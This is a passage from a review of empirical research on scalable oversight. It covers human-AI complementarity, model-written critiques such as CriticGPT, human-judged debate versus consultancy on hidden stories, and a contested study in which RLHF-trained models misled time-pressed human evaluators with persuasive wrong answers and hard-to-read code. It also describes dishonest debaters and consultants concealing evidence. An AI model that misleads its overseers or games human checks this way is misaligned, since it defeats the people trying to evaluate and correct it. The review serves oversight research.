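Suppose that a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Alone, they get 40 right from knowledge and about 15 by guessing, or 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 plus 39 right, or 79%, well above either score alone. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is similar to the real one on MMLU (57% for the person alone, 66% for the model alone and 75% for the two together). The person has also accepted all 21 of the model's errors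 on the questions they couldn't answer, and those are the errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

The person's gain over the model equals the share of questions they answer themselves, multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the model on those questions. It shrinks as the model improves, and it can turn negative if the person is sometimes wrong about what they know.

| Model alone | Rule, if the person is always right about what they know | Rule, if they are right 90% of the time |
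|---|---|---|
| 65% | 79% | 75% |
| 90% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 95.4% |

Harder questions reduce the gain in the same way, because the person knows fewer of the answers. If models and people tend to find the same questions easy, the gain is smaller from the start.

The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if the talking helped. Recchia and colleagues said only that the rule may explain some of the improvement. Their explanation also doesn't extend to QuALITY, where participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. The "if you know" part of the rule rarely applies there, because participants haven't had time to read the unfamiliar story. The gain on QuALITY more likely came from looking up the model's quotations, which is also better evidence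 of real oversight, though only for tasks that come with a trustworthy text.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a rule in which the AI system's confidence determines whether its answer or people's answer is used. The task was to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate. An AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the people they recruited averaged 75.1% individually and reached 80.6% by majority vote. The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times. When no more than 62% of its verdicts agreed, the researchers used the people's majority vote instead, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

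Under the rule, people took over 280 sentences, 15% of the total, and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. As in the invented example, multiplying that 15% by the 10.8-point difference gives the overall gain of 1.6 points. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from those that worked best on these same sentences.

### Two tests on questions people could not answer alone

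Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment using questions that participants would rarely know the answer to. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5 but not search the web, and their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, three that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong. A participant who always accepted the model's direct answer would therefore have scored 75%.

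Before the chat, participants were right 55% of the time. Half of them only chatted with the model and then reached 69%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by deferring to it. The other half also read arguments that the model had written for both options, in effect a one-turn debate, and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in what it said or worked out the answer from information it gave. The rest were mostly slips or lucky guesses. But participants' overall score of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, so their scepticism wasn't selective enough to improve on the model's original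 score.

Seeing both arguments seemed to help participants on the questions that the model had got wrong, where the half who saw both were clearly more accurate than the other half. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall scores.

The typical participant had spent about seven minutes on a question, perhaps not very carefully. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. They paid $17.50 a question and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read a written answer by GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Participants knew that most, but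 not all, of GPT-4's answers were right (the actual figure was 75%).

Half of the participants also received a list of six things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help, as participants who had it were right on 73% of questions and the others on 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 people, the list seemed to do slight harm. That effect disappeared in a second wave of 39, who had somewhat different instructions and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

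The poor quality of the suggestions was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better list might therefore have helped more.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but another two scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results don't show that GPT-4's answers were useless. But if those answers had been much more useful than an ordinary web search, the main groups should have scored noticeably higher.

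### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues also measured people's confidence in GPT-4's answer at each stage. On average, confidence rose when people read the answer and rose again after they spent 20 minutes researching it, even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

Participants' notes suggest why. One wrote that there was ["no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI"] and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another stopped after finding that the suggested lines of research agreed with the AI's answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

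Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose again that the AI is right 75% of the time. If 20 minutes of searching turns up an apparent contradiction for 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, someone who finds none should raise their confidence to 96%. If the search would expose only 20% of the wrong answers, they should raise it to just 77%. A layperson researching surgery or the law of evidence is probably closer to the second case, but may think their search would expose most mistakes.

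The study can't fully separate bias from bad luck, because even a fair researcher will sometimes find misleading evidence. A cleaner test would compare people who research the same question with and without first seeing the AI's answer, using enough people to compare their confidence. Either cause has much the same result for someone relying on such checks.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out mathematically what a check needs to count as evidence. The person runs a series of small checks on the model's claim, each with a known minimum chance of failing if the claim is false. They reject the claim at the first failure and accept it after enough passes. For a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes, they might pick a speaker at random and look up that speaker's sessions. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the person more chances to make a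 mistake and reject a true one. If someone does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim survives ten checks only 82% of the time. The guarantees depend on knowing these probabilities, and the paper tested the method only with models playing both parts. In Recchia's study, nobody could have said how likely a web search was to expose a mistake.

How an AI system presents its help also affects how much people rely on it. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of their AI rater's work on the sentences it was unsure about. People who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79% of the time when its verdict was correct, compared with 71% for unaided people, and did no worse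 than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing write-ups, similar to a one-turn debate, made no clear difference either way.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people rated the uncertain sentences with the evidence-only version, 2 points higher than when they rated them unaided. But the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and the same pool of people was improving with practice. In a later round, the same system with unaided people reached 90.3%, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. By then, showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

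In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Jain's evidence-only display comes close to an exception. It did better than showing people the AI rater's verdict and confidence, but this was on a selected set of sentences and for raters who had not yet had much practice.

### Later studies without expert graders

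The 2026 studies closest to a full sandwiching test each either omit the experts' final grading or replace the experts with a cheaper substitute.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) explicitly used the sandwich design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their task was to get a model to write the requirements for a website that a user has in mind but can't fully describe. Their system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer that they don't know or don't care. With GPT-5 as the writer, the finished document met 67% of the user's actual requirements, compared with 50% after a free conversation.

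The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 36% with free conversation to 55% with structured questions. Free conversation was a weak baseline here, because a Gemini coding tool scored 46% without asking the user anything. A more serious limitation is that models were used for almost every role. One wrote the target requirements for 37 real websites, another simulated the user, and a third graded the documents. The only real non-expert worked through ten cases. The results suggest that structured questions draw more out of a user than open chat does, but they provide little evidence about whether people can supervise work they don't understand.

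*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people without biology training on difficult biology problems. Some had access to several leading models of 2025, and others had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, those with the models were right about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without. Novices with models outscored specialists on three of the four tests that specialists had also taken, although the specialists had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI help.

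Here the experts set a standard for comparison and did not grade the novices' work. On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using it, which repeats the finding of Recchia's GPT-3.5 experiment on a larger scale. On one test, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but this did not make them better than the models. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, was an exception, with novices at 28% and the best model at 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

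Written tests may also overstate what a novice can do with a model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not significantly improve the main outcome and people who used the models more did not do better. But few people in either group completed the work, so the trial could have missed a benefit, and there were signs that people with access to the models got further before they stopped.

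## People checking model output with model-written critiques

In the chat experiments, people had to work out for themselves where the assistant might be wrong. With model-written critiques, a model points out possible flaws, and the person only has to decide whether they are real. This makes critique the shortest form of debate, in which one model answers, the same model or another one points out a flaw, and a person judges.

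The answering model gets no chance to reply, so the judge must recognise a false objection without help. If the vacation debate had ended when Alice objected that the passport would not arrive in time, the judge would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. The models learned both tasks by imitating examples from paid contractors. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

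In the main experiment, contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries came from that same model, some from people writing honestly, and the rest from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

Contractors who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws without taking much longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for contractors working alone. Some of the extra flaws could have come from people accepting false critiques. The planted flaws help test this, because the writers who planted them had recorded what they were. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. These writers also judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques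 to be valid, almost the same as the 73% for flaws listed without them.

Even with eight critiques to read, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The largest increase was in the number of minor flaws found. The task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

### Why larger models were better critics of harder output

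The researchers compared five models of different sizes, each criticising its own summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which contractors found nothing to criticise was below 15% for the weakest model and above 30% for the strongest. Even so, larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries.

A more capable model avoids the obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are subtler. But it also has more knowledge to use when reviewing, and recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. In this experiment, as models became more capable, their ability to criticise improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always happen. Results on artificial tasks such as addition were less consistent, and they did not know whether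 the trend would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Even the best model's critiques were helpful less often than human-written ones.

A model's critiques may also leave out information that the model has. To measure this, the researchers had each model write two summaries per question and compared three ways of choosing one:

- Generating: take either summary, which gives the model's average quality.
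- Spotting: take the summary that the model itself scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Stating: have the model write a critique of each summary, ask a person how serious each flaw is, and take the summary with the less serious one.

If choosing by the model's score produces better choices than choosing by its critiques, the score contains information about quality that the critiques leave out. This was true of the summaries, and the gap was about the same at every model size. Larger models wrote better critiques, but there was no sign that they were getting closer to stating every problem they could detect.

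Such a gap would weaken any training method that relies on critiques, because training wouldn't penalize a flaw that the critic never states. The measurement is rough, though, because a model's score for spotting flaws might reflect clues that would make no sense as a critique, such as a writing style typical of careless writers. On some artificial tasks, including addition, models did better at stating flaws than at spotting them, probably because the procedure for stating flaws includes an outside check that rejects false critiques.

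### Critics and paid reviewers on code

Two years later, OpenAI tried a harder task with much stronger models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes a piece of the code and explains what is wrong with it. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and tried to enforce this by checking that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name also began with "safedir" would pass the check. It also exaggerated other problems in the program.

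To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones, describe each as if they had found it in a review, and confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A separate test set used natural bugs, which contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they differed from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The natural set is limited to mistakes that a person had already caught.

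The inserted bugs also helped with training. The researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of competing critiques. The raters had a description of the inserted bug, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, perhaps because raters disagreed more often about which critiques were good.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who did not know who wrote each review preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. McAleese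 and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but both did so more often than people. This is hard to avoid, because a model that reports more bugs will catch more real ones and also report more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and varying how much they favored longer ones when choosing among them. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

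People working with CriticGPT started from its review and could delete, edit or add comments, but they mostly kept or deleted the existing ones. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those people wrote alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, so people contributed mainly by removing these. Jain and colleagues consider this a mixed result because CriticGPT beat individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. That seems fair for the number of bugs found, though having fewer false alarms is also useful.

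The critics could also find problems that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the reply with the critique and, in 24% of cases, lowered its rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" replies. Part of the difference may come from CriticGPT selecting worse replies, which is useful but different from helping a person judge a given reply. There was also no answer key to show whether the lower ratings were right.

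This study also complicates the gap between a model's ability to spot flaws and its ability to state them. The researchers trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model's detection score is therefore not an upper limit on what its critiques can reveal.

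### From finding flaws to choosing the right answer

Both OpenAI teams also tried a harder test, in which people had to choose the better of two outputs, and critiques helped much less. Saunders and colleagues used the combined judgment of five people as the standard for comparing summaries. Critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, but any improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

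McAleese and colleagues used competitive programming problems, for which automatic tests show whether a solution works. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. To find pairs that were hard enough, the researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT, but an early version of the critic wrote only one critique of each. They suspected that this imbalance in computation explained the result, but did not test critics that used much more of it.

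A list of flaws is not enough to choose between answers, because a good answer can have flaws too. The critic also has to identify which flaws are important. For one summary about US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five of the model's distinct critiques concerned the spelling of "principals". Correcting the word to "principles" is helpful, but it doesn't help a person judge whether the summary reports his views accurately.

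Saunders and colleagues met this difficulty when they simulated a two-step debate, in which an answer fails if the judge finds the critique of it helpful. The judge was a model trained to predict helpfulness, and its task was to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Choosing the best of many critiques made the judge more accurate, but never as accurate as a model that simply scored each summary for flaws. They suggested that a judge trained to recognise severe flaws, rather than helpful critiques, might do better.

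Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people choose better answers when they see critiques and critiques of those critiques. The 32 participants, all graduates, answered multiple-choice exam questions that were too hard for most of them. At each stage, they saw more output from Qwen2.5 models, which outperformed them on these exams.

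| What people saw | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Plus two model answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Plus two critiques of the answers | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| Plus two critiques of the critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

Wen, Lou and colleagues regard the results as encouraging. However, most of the improvement came from just seeing the model's answers. If each exam had 64 questions, as in the study's other tests, adding critiques gained between one and five correct answers, and adding the next layer lost some of these. People who saw the critiques scored 2 to 6 points higher than the model when it reviewed the same material, but they could have done so partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest.

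In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater's full write-up gave a verdict on a sentence and reasons for it, much as a critique does. The write-up raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, even though the instructions warned them of this in several places. Showing only the evidence avoided this harm, so a critique is probably safer when it directs people to something they can check, such as a line of code or a passage in a story.

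The 2024 work on code strengthened the earlier finding that model-written critiques help people notice flaws. The evidence that critiques help people reach correct verdicts is still weak, and much of it comes from models much less capable than those of late 2026.

### When a model is trained to pass human checks

In the 2024 RLHF study by Wen and colleagues, people checked outputs under a time limit and without a critic. The 35 people who judged answers about QuALITY stories could read the story and the model's argument, and the ten students who judged programs could write tests and run the code.

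| | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general-purpose reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. On the stories they used the full three minutes both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's code was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. One of its programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

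In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the question-answering result, which had seemed the harder one to dismiss. The training program cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, leaving too little information to answer roughly 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models' input didn't include the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In a rerun, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, almost every time.

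Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model and gave the full story to both that model and the general-purpose reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. That definition is narrow because it excludes cases where a model becomes more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human study or test the reward model built for the task.

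In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design, arguing that shortened inputs are common in training software and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either limitation. The error rates are good evidence that people can miss persuasive mistakes under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models that make such mistakes.

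The programming result is less affected. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward for programs was deliberately weak, though, so this result may also exaggerate what a careful developer would see.

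The people in this study had no critics to help them, so it doesn't show whether critiques would have protected them. A critic trained on human approval could also learn to invent convincing flaws. CriticGPT had some protection against this, because its raters knew about a real bug in most of the code. The check on "flawless" replies comes closest to directly testing whether critiques protect people, since ChatGPT had itself been trained on human approval. CriticGPT led contractors to problems that others had missed, but no one can say how many it missed, because there was no answer key.

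## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a full debate, the other side can answer a critic's objections. In 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University reported the first clear evidence that such debates help human judges on a realistic task. The debates were about stories hidden from the judges.

### How a hidden-text debate works

Their design, which later studies adapted, has four steps:

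1. The researchers take a hard QuALITY question, keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater at random.
2. Both debaters can read the whole story. The judge can't, and starts by stating how likely each answer seems.
3. Each debater writes an opening speech of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations from the story, which appear highlighted so that the judge knows they are genuine.
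4. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters speak in turn.

The highlighting guarantees only that the quoted words are in the story. A debater can still cut a passage short or leave out a later scene that reverses its meaning. The judge relies on the opposing debater, who has the same text and is trying to win, to point out what is missing.

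The researchers paid judges by the hour and ranked them by average score. The score for a debate was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so judges do better on average by being honest about their uncertainty. A debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length, so a losing debater had no reason to give up early.

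Consultancies followed the same rules, except that the lone adviser had twice as much space, which kept the amount of text per round equal.

### Student debaters and human judges

The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

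Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds and revealing 3.5% of the story, compared with 4 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. The gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy averaged 11 points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Judges were still overconfident after debates, as those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better on average by skipping the consultancy and answering 50%.

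The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also began in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. After the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still barely significant (p = 0.049).

One pair of transcripts shows what an opponent can add. The judge must decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sells weapons to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, not that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The honest side pointed to later passages, in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car and the arrested Cubans complain that "a fat little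 Russian" has framed them. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about a disturbance. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice or the complaint. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence but suspected that the consultant might be hiding something.

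Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, but the failure was common. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

The mistakes in debates had different causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after switching which side they favored, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning that decided it. Each format produced only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages are rough.

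The researchers found the pattern encouraging. Honest debaters should make fewer mistakes as they become more skilled, whereas more skilled consultants should be better at hiding evidence. But skill also helps the dishonest debater, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judges might have done well partly because the students had not discovered the best ways to lie.

### GPT-4 in place of the students

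The same study included debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 replaced the students and people still judged. The judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

GPT-4 used the story badly. Its debaters together quoted 127 new characters per round, out of a possible 500, while the students quoted 362. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for the students. On the question about Pashkov, both GPT-4 debaters kept quoting the line about a disturbance, although it supports only one of the answers. Judges also rated GPT-4 well below the students at responding to an opponent.

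GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges could spot its clumsy lies, but its weak arguments for the right answer left them in doubt. Some judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggested that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had made it bad at deception, and that better prompts might have made it a better debater.

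Replacing GPT-4 with students raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. The researchers saw this as a sign that debate will become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment compared only two levels of skill and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either of the human results.

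### Making model debaters more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested many more levels of skill. All the debaters were models, while the judges included both models and people. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote up to 150 words without seeing the other's speech for that round. Consultants could write up to 300 words. A program marked each quotation as verified if its words exactly matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

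The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly through a method called best-of-N. The debater writes up to 32 versions of its speech, and a second model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, picks one. Like the judge, the second model can't see the story. It reads each version beside a dummy reply from the opponent and chooses the one that makes the debater's answer seem most likely to be correct. Another method, in which a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it, worked less well.

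To measure persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament between 20 debaters based on four models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping answers, so that nobody gained from having the easier side. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players:

chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Neither selecting the speeches nor calculating the ratings required knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use the same procedure on questions that nobody can answer yet.

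For the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo generated 16 versions of each argument and used the best one, in both debate and consultancy. The table shows the results alongside those of Michael and colleagues.

| Who argued, and who judged | Direct answering, no story | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, human judges (Michael) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, human judges (Michael) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
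| GPT-4 Turbo, human judges (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo as judge (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story and 48% with neither the story nor a debate, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. The 48% is no better than guessing, which suggests that the model had not memorised the answers. Weaker judges gained much less from debate. Dan Valentine, who co-wrote the study, later wrote that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

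Even the best model judge favoured longer arguments, and it sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. In about a quarter of those reversals, it was more than 98% confident in both verdicts. The researchers therefore limited the length of speeches and ran each judgment in both orders.

The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers chose the judges from 30 candidates by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without checking how often they were right. If anything, judges were underconfident after debates. After reading a finished debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

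### Judge accuracy as persuasiveness rose

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The trend also appeared with two other judge models, in debates whose speeches had not been selected to suit those models. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants persuaded it more often.

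This contrast is partly a result of the setup. A consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to reject one of the two identical debaters. Accuracy in debate could still have fallen if more persuasive debaters had mostly become better at defending wrong answers, so its rise is evidence that they did not.

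The model judge was also too trusting for a fair test of consultancy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York team said the judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 94% of true cases and 86% of false ones would score the 54% shown in the table. The low score is partly due to GPT-4 Turbo, since human judges reached 78% in consultancy.

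There is less evidence for the trend in human judges. People were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, based on Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. But their accuracy was nearly the same for those two debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart, even though Claude 2.1 was only 62 points from the GPT-4 Turbo debater. Evidently, different things persuade models and people. In earlier tests with various GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% whatever prompts and selection methods the researchers used. These results are better evidence that people judge more accurately with strong debaters than with weak ones than that their accuracy improves steadily as debaters become more persuasive.

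### What changed between the two sets of model debaters

Human accuracy in debates between models rose from 78% in the first study to 88% in the second, while accuracy in consultancies barely changed. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the second team had made models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, selected its best speeches and rewrote its instructions several times. In the instructions, they told debaters that repeating a quotation would gain them nothing. Stronger debaters in the tournament used more verified quotations, and GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer quotations than the other models. These changes address the weaknesses that Michael and colleagues had found in GPT-4.

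Selecting the best of 16 speeches can't have been essential, however. In their first test with people, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context GPT-4 as the New York team, without selection, and debate still beat consultancy. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small course project by Fleming, also found a benefit without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness. Other differences between the studies may matter more. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, so judges couldn't stop too early. They also kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and they recruited different judges. No experiment varied these differences one at a time.

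Both teams examined their judges' mistakes, and a verdict could have several causes:

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Student debates | Student consultancies | Model debates | Model consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge missed evidence or a clear argument | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
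| Honest side didn't answer its opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |

The models failed in much the same ways as the students, but poor use of evidence caused a larger share of the mistakes in their debates. Often the honest debater never quoted a sentence from the story that would have settled the question.

### Why these debates helped when those of 2022 did not

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that written arguments about QuALITY stories did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues suggested that their own result differed because their judges never saw the story and could ask questions, and because a debate could always continue for another round, which put pressure on liars. Better debaters and verified quotations may also have contributed. Nobody repeated the 2022 experiment while changing one feature at a time, but Khan and colleagues varied most of these features in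 debates where the judge could not see the text.

Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5 became much less accurate with more. A single exchange can therefore be enough when the text is hidden, at least for model judges. Human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in a debate and asked questions or read a finished one.

Debater skill did matter in the tournament, but raters had given the 2022 arguments good marks.

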